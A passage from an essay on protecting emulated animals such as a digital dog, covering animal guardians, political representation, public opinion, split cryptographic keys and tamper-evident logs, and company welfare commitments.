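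Countries with strict rules could refuse to accept results obtained under weaker ones. Since 2013 the European Union has banned the sale of cosmetics newly tested on animals, even if the tests took place elsewhere. Medicines regulators could likewise reject data from emulated animals kept in worse conditions than their own rules allowed. This would affect drug companies, but not someone running a stolen copy of an emulated dog for fun.

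### Guardians and voters

A public guardian would avoid the perverse incentive, because a salaried official earns no more when a dog suffers. The Swiss canton of Zurich had an official lawyer for animals in cruelty cases from 1992 to 2010. The last, Antoine Goetschel, lost a case against an angler over how long he had taken to land a pike. In 2010 about 70 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal for such lawyers in every canton, and Zurich abolished its own. Connecticut has had a milder version since 2016, in which judges can appoint a volunteer lawyer or law student as an advocate in cases of cruelty to cats and dogs.

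A guardian for emulated animals could have the right to inspect them at any time, which an outsider wouldn't have. But a salaried guardian gains nothing by finding abuse, and might do very little. Lawmakers could let outsiders sue only if the guardian had received evidence of abuse and failed to act.

Animals could also have representatives in politics. Chomanski mentions a 2022 survey of such proposals by Pablo Magaña and thinks that anything that worked for living animals might work for emulated ones too. The Animal Sentience Committee is a very mild example, because ministers have to respond to its criticism but it can't overrule them.

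Chomanski doubts that voters would care enough about emulations to find out whether the government was protecting them. Voters do sometimes protect animals at their own expense. In 2018 about 63 per cent of Californian voters approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from tightly confined animals. But an emulated dog on a server would be much easier to ignore than a pig in a crate, which most people can picture.

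### Who would hold the keys?

Chomanski quotes Sandberg's suggestion that emulated people could be protected by encryption, tamper-resistant hardware and legal ownership of the machines they run on. An emulated dog can't own a computer or keep a password, so people would have to hold the keys to its software. Chomanski objects that the people holding the keys would be no more trustworthy than anyone else.

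Dividing the key would reduce the danger. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key among three people so that any two can use it but one alone can't. The keeper, a public guardian and a regulator could each hold a share. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being willing to abuse the dog, the chance that at least two of them would be is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent,

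compared with 5 per cent for a single key holder. The risk would be higher if all three thought that the dog was only a program, because their decisions would no longer be independent.

Some commands are more dangerous than others, so they could require different levels of agreement.

| Command | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|
| Feed the dog, play with it or check on it | The keeper's staff, without a key |
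| Pause it in an emergency | Any one key holder |
| Edit its brain or restore a backup | Any two key holders |
| Copy it or move it to another machine | The regulator and one other |
| Delete it | All three |

The hardware would still be a weak point. A computer normally has to decrypt the dog's data to run the emulation, and security researchers have repeatedly broken into chips designed to keep such data secret.

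An activity log would record each command, who gave it and when. If each entry contained a digital fingerprint of the one before, and the guardian regularly received the latest fingerprint, the keeper couldn't secretly change earlier entries. The European Union already requires every laboratory dog and cat to have its own history file covering its whole life. A log for an emulated dog could be far more detailed and include activity in its pain pathways. It would make investigations cheaper for guardians, insurers and outsiders with a right to see it. But it wouldn't record what happened to a stolen copy running on someone else's computer.

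### Public opinion and company promises

Few of these measures will become law unless people think that emulated animals matter. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has asked US adults how much moral concern they should show for various artificial beings, including exact digital copies of animals. Its best-known results are about sentient AI in general. In 2023, 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69 per cent supported banning it. Some people may support a ban because they fear AI rather than sympathise with it, so we can't assume that all 69 per cent would care about an emulated dog, though they might still vote for a law against making one.

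Companies could act before governments do. Andregg expressed concern about what the Eon fly might experience, but a useful welfare policy would commit the company to rules that outsiders could check, such as who may copy an animal, when staff must pause it and what happens to it when a project ends.

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A company that made emulated dogs could make the same promise about every dog's file, but the promise would end with the company. It would be safer to pay for the dog's care in advance, through a trust that the company's creditors couldn't claim.
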